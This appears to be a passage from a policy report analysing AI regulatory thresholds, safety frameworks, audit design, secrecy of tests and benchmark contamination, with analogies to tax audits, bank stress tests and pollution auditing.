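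In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped using the framework to track whether its models were dangerously persuasive. That September, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.

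In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security level had to withstand. About a week later it applied that level to Claude Opus 4. A larger revision followed in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and replaces the firm commitment to pause with regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety. Anthropic said that if one company paused alone, less careful competitors might set the pace. It also said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one.

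These arguments are reasonable, and a company should correct mistakes in its framework. But Anthropic narrowed its security requirement just as it was about to need the narrower version, and outsiders can't tell whether the engineering or the deadline prompted the change. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to justify any material change within 30 days. This makes quiet changes harder, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less or to use vaguer words, since a court could hold them to a precise commitment.

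### Measuring whether AI research is speeding up

Anthropic has tried to make one of its thresholds more objective. Under its framework, a doubling of the pace of AI progress counts as a dramatic acceleration that calls for stronger safeguards. To check for this, Anthropic scores its models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, fits one straight line to the leading models' scores up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, and compares the slopes.

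Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the earlier trend. The test result depended on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio is just under two with one choice and far above two with the other. The higher figure depends mostly on two models released two months apart. If the same gain between them had taken four months, the ratio would have been about 2.1. A developer could therefore lower the measured slope by waiting to announce a strong model. The test is also valid only if every point on the index represents the same amount of progress, which Lewis disputes.

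Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers, but didn't publish the details. An informal survey of 130 employees suggested that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic warned that such quick estimates were unreliable, and thought productivity would have to rise fortyfold to double the pace of progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold increase would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only one point above the old trend, which suggests that the jump may have been temporary. Because it was weaker than Mythos Preview, it wasn't used to calculate the frontier's slope.

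The index was useful here because it alerted people to something unusual and gave them figures to debate, but the figures weren't enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

### The Microsoft-OpenAI clause

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI has relied in turn on judgment, a number, a panel of experts and dates. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, so it could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology.

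The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence but is a poor measure of it. OpenAI might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements on an ordinary chatbot. A system that could do almost any job might earn little if competitors gave away an equally good one. The test also reportedly concerned the ability to generate profits, so someone would still have had to judge whether a profit forecast was credible.

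OpenAI and Microsoft made a new agreement in October 2025 that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. Each had the money and motive to challenge weak evidence from the other, a protection that a safety regulator usually lacks. The companies' announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would recognise AGI.

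OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. Neither company can manipulate a date or dispute whether it has arrived. Fixed dates work well for dividing money between two companies, but a safety law can't rely on them in the same way because nobody knows when a dangerous model will appear.

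### Letting a number open the inquiry

Many defenders of compute thresholds favour using the number to trigger an inquiry and then letting officials decide. An example with invented figures shows the benefits and drawbacks. Developers release 100 models in a year, ten of which need extra safeguards. A compute threshold catches nine of the ten, along with 31 harmless models. Officials who examine a model reach the right answer 90% of the time.

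| Design | Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | Harmless models burdened, out of 90 | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number decides | 9 | 31 | 0 |
| Officials examine every model | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| The number opens an inquiry, officials decide | About 8 | About 3 | 40 |

The combination spares most harmless models and takes officials less than half the work of examining every model. But it catches slightly fewer dangerous models than either method alone, because a model must both exceed the threshold and be flagged by officials. Developers can also still game it. If they brought three of the dangerous models under the threshold, the combination would catch only five or six, while officials who examined every model would still catch nine.

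The European version reduces both problems. A model above the threshold has the extra duties unless its developer proves that it shouldn't, so the safeguards stay in place if an inquiry is inconclusive. If this burden of proof cut wrongful exemptions from 10% to 2%, the combined design would again catch almost nine of the ten dangerous models, but it would also exempt fewer harmless ones. Officials may also be able to catch dangerous models below the threshold by designating them, but they have to learn about those models first, and developers have no duty to notify them about models below the threshold.

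Using judgment also requires enough staff. The Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. If each inquiry took four people three months, the 40 inquiries in the example would occupy the whole safety unit for a year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

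Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

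Judgment also produces errors. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about general-purpose AI into the law instead of resolving it, because "systemic risk" is such a flexible category. Two officials could reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer could struggle to predict either. Companies and governments can also lobby for favorable decisions. The French and German campaign shows that they can lobby over a fixed number too if officials can change it. But outsiders can notice a proposal to move a threshold much more easily than a series of lenient decisions about individual models.

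Officials can also come to depend on the companies they oversee without lobbying. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms the developers still partly define. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. This would give officials better information, but they might also adopt the views of the people they work beside. Martino Lena instead proposes a public taxonomy that would describe developers' choices without dictating them. An official could then ask why one developer stopped testing after ten attempts when another made a hundred.

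## Should the thresholds and tests behind AI rules be public or secret?

The EU publishes its threshold of 10^25 operations, but officials who test models for dangerous abilities keep many of their questions private. Regulators can decide separately whether to reveal the indicator, the threshold, the content of their tests, and the timing and targets of their checks. Tax authorities and bank supervisors mixed openness and secrecy long before AI laws existed.

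| | US income tax | US bank stress tests before the 2025 reform | AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Taxable income: public | Capital left after an imaginary recession: public | Training compute: public |
| Threshold | Tax brackets: public | Required capital: public | 10^25 or 10^26 operations: public |
| Content of the test | Auditors' guides: mostly public | Recession public, models partly secret | Questions often private |
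| Timing and targets | Formula for choosing returns: secret | Date for valuing trading positions: varied within five months | Yearly audits in Illinois, no fixed schedule in the EU |

### Could a threshold be secret?

In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, for carrying tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. An EU regulation banned certain objects from aircraft cabins, but the list was in an annex that the EU hadn't published. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. A secret compute threshold would probably be unenforceable for the same reason.

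In 1984, the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished rules for how people should behave from rules for how officials should respond. People have to know the rules of conduct to obey them, but they don't have to know how officials choose whom to investigate.

Secrecy would reduce bunching, though. In the earlier example, a developer would cut its model by up to 10% to stay below a known threshold and avoid $5 million in compliance costs. If it knew only that the threshold was between 10^25 and 2×10^25 operations, with every value equally likely, shrinking the model by 1% of 10^25 operations would lower its chance of having to comply by one percentage point, for an expected saving of $50,000. With the same assumptions about lost profit, the developer would trim only about half a percent.

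A regulator could get the same effect openly with a lottery. A model's chance of facing the full duties would rise steadily from zero at 10^25 operations to 100% at 2×10^25. Developers would know the odds in advance and have little reason to stop at any particular number. But two equally dangerous models could face different duties, which would be hard to defend if the exempt one caused harm.

### When to announce an inspection

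A firm that cares only about money obeys a rule if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose ten developers could each gain $2 million by under-reporting their compute, the penalty is $10 million, and an audit always uncovers a false report. A developer then reports honestly if its chance of an audit is above 20%.

If a regulator can audit only one of ten companies a year and might pick any of them, each faces a 10% chance of an audit, which is too low to give any of them a reason to be honest. If the regulator instead draws four names by lot and announces that it will audit one of them, each of those four faces a 25% chance, which is high enough to make them comply.

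| Audits a year | Honest developers without an announcement | Best announcement | Honest developers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | One audit among four named developers | 4 |
| 2 | 0 (the penalty only just cancels the gain) | Two audits among nine named developers | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | None needed | 10 |

Announcing the targets therefore helps when the regulator has too few inspectors to deter everyone. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, use similar reasoning to explain why police alternate between light and unusually heavy checks. They found support for the theory in Belgian traffic data. An earlier draft, *Estimating Deterrence Effects Using Random Crackdowns* (2004), describes crackdowns that police announce in advance and explains that crackdowns let researchers measure the deterrent effect of policing.

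The advantage can disappear if developers' gains differ. If gains are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, each extra percentage point of audit risk deters the same number of developers wherever the regulator applies it. Each audit then deters one developer on average, with or without an announcement.

Announcing an inspection can also lead a developer to move a violation instead of stopping it. Suppose a developer has two data centres and expects one inspection. If it knows which site the inspectors will visit, it can move an unreported training run to the other for $300,000 and keep $1.7 million of its $2 million gain. If it doesn't know, it faces a 50% chance of a $10 million penalty and does better to comply. Announcing the date creates the same problem, because a developer can postpone a run until the inspectors have left. A developer can't change its identity as easily, so a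 regulator short of staff could name the companies it may inspect but keep the sites and dates secret.

Regulators can also announce how they will choose targets without naming anyone. Lemos and Stein (2010) describe this as a "strategic" way of enforcing the law. For example, if police pursue only the fastest drivers, each driver slows down to avoid being among them, which puts pressure on the next fastest. An AI regulator could promise to audit the developers whose reported compute falls furthest below what their chips could have done. Some of these would be honest companies that use their chips inefficiently, so the gap should lead to an audit and not directly to a penalty.

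Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, find that regular reviews work best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random ones when it mainly wants to keep firms careful. Yearly audits like those in Illinois give the public regular information, but unannounced checks in between would better discourage a developer from relaxing its safeguards after the auditors leave.

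### The tax authority's secret formula

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), publishes its forms, instructions and many of its auditors' guides, but not the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. The IRS builds this formula from detailed audits of randomly chosen returns, which show what combinations of entries tend to accompany unpaid tax. It then uses the formula to score other returns, and staff look at those with high scores. If taxpayers knew the formula, they could keep a false deduction just small enough to avoid attention.

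In the 1970s, Philip and Susan Long sued the IRS for data from its random audits. In 1981 Congress allowed the IRS to withhold its selection standards if publishing them would seriously impair tax enforcement. Withholding them is compatible with fair notice, because taxpayers can work out what they owe without knowing how the IRS selects returns to audit. And because some audits are random, nobody can reduce their chance of an audit to zero by learning the formula.

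But secrecy can hide official mistakes. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't record race. Much of the difference came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. The IRS uses a separate system to select those audits. The researchers could find this because they had access to confidential tax records. An AI regulator with a secret selection method would need outside reviewers with similar access.

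### Testing banks with partly secret models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), 21 models estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters of an imaginary recession. Since 2020 the result has helped to determine how much capital the bank needs, through a buffer:

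buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year of planned dividends

A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5% needs a buffer of 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets.

Before each test, the Fed published the hypothetical recession scenario but not the full models. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) reports that the Fed described the models only broadly until 2018. From 2019 it revealed more about some equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios.

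Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse when it is best for regulators to keep their stress-test models secret from banks. Banks can game the test if they know the models, but may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing if they don't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank could earn $10 million by lending to small businesses. It thinks there is a 20% chance that these loans would make it fail the test under the regulator's secret model, in which case it would lose $60 million. The expected loss of $12 million exceeds the gain, so the bank doesn't lend, even if it would have passed. The regulator could publish the model or make the test easier. If an easier test cut the chance of failure to 10%, the expected loss would be $6 million and the bank would lend, but weaker banks could also pass.

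Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure may still be best, for example when capital shortfalls do little damage or when banks have a strong appetite for risk. In the second case, a bank would lend even without knowing the model. If the loans earned $20 million, the bank would make all of them, including any that would cause it to fail the test. Telling it which loans those are could stop it from making them.

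The Federal Reserve's stress test results became predictable even though the tests were partly secret. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala found that projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated among banks that took both tests. They recommended more varied scenarios. According to American Banker, the results had become predictable partly because the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilised. A bank with the same loans should have similar losses in the same kind of recession, so predictability isn't necessarily a fault, but a test that only repeats last year's result provides little new information.

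Partial secrecy didn't prevent gaming either. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr, describes "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s. These short-term contracts would pay out in a recession like the one in the test, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. The hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, though renewing them in a real downturn would have been prohibitively expensive. This was substitution, since the banks really bought the contracts, but it improved their test results much more than their safety.

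A stress test with fully public models had failed even more seriously. A regulator used it to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that finance American mortgages. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) say in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* that it "failed spectacularly". In their later paper, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, they point out that the regulator never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force. Publication may have made updating harder, but a secret model that nobody updated would have gone out of date too.

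### The Fed publishes its models

Banking associations sued the Fed in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed released the models' equations and coefficients, and proposed to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models.

The proposal relied on timing to limit gaming. The Fed would publish each scenario around October 15 but test the bank's balance sheet as it stood on September 30, so the bank couldn't adjust it after seeing the scenario. For trading positions, the Fed could choose any date in a full year instead of a five-month window, which would make it harder for banks to look safe only when tested. The drawback is that the balance sheets would be three months older. A bank could also still study this year's models and rearrange its assets for next year's test.

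Among supporters of publication, Miran (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that it would increase trust, make requirements more predictable and improve the rules through outside criticism. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, had objected that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the models' accuracy, and that inaccurate models can misdirect banks' resources. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, also complained that results were volatile and that there was no meaningful appeals process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

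Barr cast the only vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he warned that banks would crowd into assets whose risk the models underestimate. Banks would also object to estimates that were too harsh but not to those that were too lenient, so their comments would gradually weaken the test. If publishing the models turned out to be a mistake, the Fed couldn't make them secret again until it had changed them substantially.

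Some of Barr's figures concern new models rather than publication. He calculated that changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. Fed staff expected changes to the income models to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

The reform also sets a threshold for the Fed, which must seek public comment before making a material change. The staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a change as material if it moves any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or moves the ratios by at least 0.1 points on average. An official could therefore save time by splitting a large change into several small ones, much as a firm might split in two to avoid a rule for large employers.

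In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' stress test capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr objected that the freeze kept the buffers at outdated levels, and saw it as evidence that public comment makes the tests stagnate (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The June test then produced the smallest fall in banks' total capital since the 2020 reform, but it didn't change the buffers (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

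The Fed adopted the reform on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to 鲍 (*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years.

It is too early to tell whether Barr was right about gaming. Researchers could find out by checking whether banks increasingly hold assets for which the Fed's models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do. The 2025 proposal acknowledged the risk of gaming, but Barr noted that it didn't estimate the effect on capital.

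### Private questions and dangerous details

AI regulators have a stronger reason to hide test questions than the Fed had to hide its models. A bank has to rearrange billions of dollars of assets to exploit a published model, but a developer can cheaply train on published questions, and may do so by accident, as the SWE-bench case showed.

Publishing test questions about weapons can also be dangerous. Readers may learn from a detailed test of whether a model can help make a virus more infectious which steps matter. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published more than 3,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in a benchmark called WMDP. They removed sensitive material and tested related knowledge instead. Other researchers can inspect such a benchmark, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model could help with an actual attack than a high score on a test that included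 the sensitive material.

Errors are harder to find when test questions are private. OpenAI's engineers could identify broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could read the tasks. If 30% of a regulator's private questions were broken, developers might never learn why their models had failed. A regulator could let vetted outsiders check the questions, and it could publish harmless sample questions, as the Fed did with its hypothetical loans. It can also publish the number of questions and attempts, which would help readers judge the result without helping developers train for the test.

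Governments differ in what they publish about their evaluations. In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, released results for five models but identified them only by colours. Readers could learn what leading models could do, but couldn't compare the results with a particular developer's claims. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation named the DeepSeek models it had evaluated and published their scores, including some from private tests. Anonymity may encourage developers to cooperate when testing is voluntary, but a regulator with legal powers has less need to offer it.

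California's SB 53 lets AI developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers still can't tell whether a redaction hides instructions an attacker could use or an embarrassing test result. An outside reviewer could read the unredacted version and say whether the missing passages would change the report's conclusion.

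### What to publish and what to keep back

| | Publish | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator and threshold | Definition, value and counting rules | Nothing |
| Tests | Subjects, scoring, number of questions and attempts, samples | Questions still in use, dangerous details |
| Checks | Penalties, share of developers audited each year, results | Sites, dates and selection formula |

The main arguments for public thresholds are legal principle and the need to plan. French firms and American banks responded to public thresholds by misreporting or by bunching just below them, so these thresholds need checks that firms can't predict. The case for keeping test questions private is stronger in AI than in banking, because AI developers can copy answers so easily. There is little direct evidence on how much secrecy improves compute audits, because regulators have barely begun conducting them.

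Regulators should publish the share of developers they audit, because a developer that doesn't know the risk of an audit may assume it is zero and not be deterred. They could keep the dates secret without making surprise visits by choosing them afterwards, as the Fed does when it examines banks' trading positions. At the end of a year, auditors would pick a week at random and ask for that week's chip records. The developer would have to follow the rules all year, provided that it couldn't alter the records later.

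Barr proposed that a published formula set banks' capital requirements, and that the Fed use secret stress tests mainly to find weaknesses and question the banks about them. He accepted that the formula would fit individual banks less well. In Europe, the public compute threshold could similarly impose duties automatically, while private tests helped officials decide which other models to investigate. If the Commission designated a model because of a private test, the developer would need a way to dispute the result. An independent expert could check the questions and the model's answers without showing the developer the questions.

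## Which ways of measuring keep an indicator informative?

Keeping test questions secret does little good if the people who run the test want to please the company they are testing. Companies choose and pay their own auditors in accounting, credit rating and much environmental regulation. A large experiment in India tested the effects of changing that arrangement.

### Who pays the auditor

Factories in the state of Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. In a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the terms of these audits for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

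The other factories kept the usual system, in which each factory hired its own auditor for about 24,000 rupees. Doing an audit properly required three visits, samples and laboratory work, which cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

To find the true pollution levels, engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places. These are the results for soot and dust at factories under the usual system.

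| Reading | Auditors' reports | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |

The pollution levels that auditors reported bunched just below the legal limit while the actual levels did not, so this was relabelling, as with the French firms that declared 49 employees. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

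In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing auditors' incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the soot and dust reports under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the independent measurements.

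The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants. That estimate depends on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so a factory slightly above it risked little from an honest report.

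The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

### The audit terms in Illinois

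For the yearly audits that start in Illinois in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill sets terms that are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the experiment. (California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins.)

| | Gujarat's usual system | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A lottery | The developer |
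| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | It could in practice | Only on accuracy | No |
| Re-checks of the auditor's work | Very few | 20% of readings | Not in the audit terms |
| Limit on rehiring | Three years in a row | Not needed | Not in the audit terms |

The law also bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that this condition is in the signed act. This stops a developer from buying a favourable report outright, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again next year. Gujarat's old system also had formal safeguards, including the power to strip dishonest auditors of their licence, but the auditors still misreported.

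Illinois gives auditors good access. They can read unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying and insist that they work on its premises. Their report must explain their methods and any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. But auditors assess whether the developer complied with the law's framework requirements, so they could approve a company that follows a weak framework.

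A state agency could collect the fees and choose auditors at random from an approved list. It could also have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a developer can store the exact model the auditor tested, while pollution could change between an audit and the re-check. The main difficulty is that there are few qualified auditors. With only three on the list, a developer would get the same one every third year on average, and each auditor would know it was likely to work for that developer again.

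Donors can also pay for evaluations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. METR has been willing to criticise these companies. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that the section on AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was too small (METR, 2026).

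METR still depends on developers for information. Anthropic invited it to study internal data for about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Redaction had mattered much less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

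### How to replace test questions without losing the scale

A held-out set, meaning questions that testers keep from developers, becomes less informative over time. Someone may leak the questions, and a tester who runs a model on the developer's own servers has to send the questions there, even if the answers stay private. Strong models also eventually solve almost all the questions. A rotating test addresses both problems by replacing its questions in stages.

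1. Experts write new questions to the same specification as the old ones, and other experts solve them to find mistakes.
2. The tester adds the new questions but keeps some old ones, called anchor items, in both versions.
3. The tester retires questions that have leaked, turned out to be faulty or become too easy, and can then publish them so that outsiders can check their quality.
4. The anchor items show how scores on the new version compare with scores on the old one.

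Suppose model A answers 70% of the old test and 60% of the anchor items correctly, and model B later answers 66% of the new test and 72% of the same anchor items correctly. B scores lower overall only because the new test is harder. On the anchor items, A's odds of a correct answer are 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) and B's are 2.57 (72 ÷ 28), which is 1.71 times as high. If that ratio holds for the other questions, B's odds on the old test would be about 4 (1.71 × 70 ÷ 30), equivalent to a score of about 80%.

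Anchor items have been in use the longest, so they are the most likely to leak. If leaks had raised B's anchor score to 80%, the same calculation would give B 86% on the old test. Testers can look for anchor items that have suddenly become easier than questions that used to be about as hard, and drop them.

School surveys such as PISA have long used anchor items because last year's pupils can't come back and take this year's test. AI testers can often do better by running the old model on the new questions. This works only while the old model is available, and developers regularly withdraw models.

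### How many questions are enough?

Every fixed test is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model answers 70% of 400 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. Its score will usually be within about 4.5 points of what it would get on an endless supply of similar questions. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

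A tester with 1,600 questions therefore has to choose between a more precise test now and fresh tests later. Using all the questions at once gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. Dividing them into four tests of 400 provides a fresh test each year for four years but doubles the standard error. Linking the versions so that their scores can be compared adds more error. With 100 anchor items, the 80% in the example could easily be five points too high or too low.

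Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions on which they disagree matter. Suppose two models take the same 400-question test and disagree on 60 questions. The first gets 36 of those right and the second gets 24. The first therefore leads by three percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so its lead could be luck.

### What fresh questions reveal

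In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked how much of models' success on GSM8K came from memory. GSM8K, a popular test made up of school arithmetic problems, had been public since 2021. The researchers had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, without help from AI, and called the set GSM1k.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems (an early draft gave 13). Models that were better at reproducing the old problems word for word tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. With tests of this size, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of nearly two points, so a drop of 2 points, unlike one of 8, could easily be due to chance.

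Mathematics competitions supply fresh questions every year. The MathArena project, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues described in 2025, tests models soon after each competition, before developers can train on the problems. The researchers used human competitors' results to allow for differences in difficulty, and found strong signs that models had already seen the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 8 points, and the test can reveal only large effects.

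The gap is larger on programming tests but harder to interpret. In 2025, researchers who built SWE-bench-Live from recent problems in public software found that one agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of them, compared with 43% of SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks also came from many more projects, some of which may have been harder. GSM1k was carefully matched for difficulty, so its smaller gap is better evidence of memorisation.

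### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, with answers a computer could check. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the project. OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted in January 2025 that the organisation should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was also preparing a held-out set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

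When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than in OpenAI's own test. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had let its model use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers, so outsiders had good reason to suspect the higher score, and OpenAI couldn't easily prove that it hadn't trained on the problems.

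Epoch added a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4, in July 2025. Two were public examples. OpenAI had access to 28 of the others, and Epoch withheld the questions and solutions of the remaining 20. In January 2026, Epoch compared the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the 28 problems with its results on the 20 withheld ones.

| Tier 4 problems | Solved by GPT-5.2 Pro | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had access | 5 of 28 | 18% |
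| Held out | 10 of 20 | 50% |

OpenAI's model did much worse on the problems the company could see than on the withheld ones. Training on the visible problems should have had the opposite effect, so there was no sign of cheating. But the withheld problems may have been easier, which could hide a small advantage. A tester could check by giving both sets to Google's and Anthropic's models. If those models did better on the withheld problems by a much larger margin than OpenAI's did, OpenAI's access probably helped.

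Mathematicians wrote the Tier 4 problems to stay difficult for AI for years, and the best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

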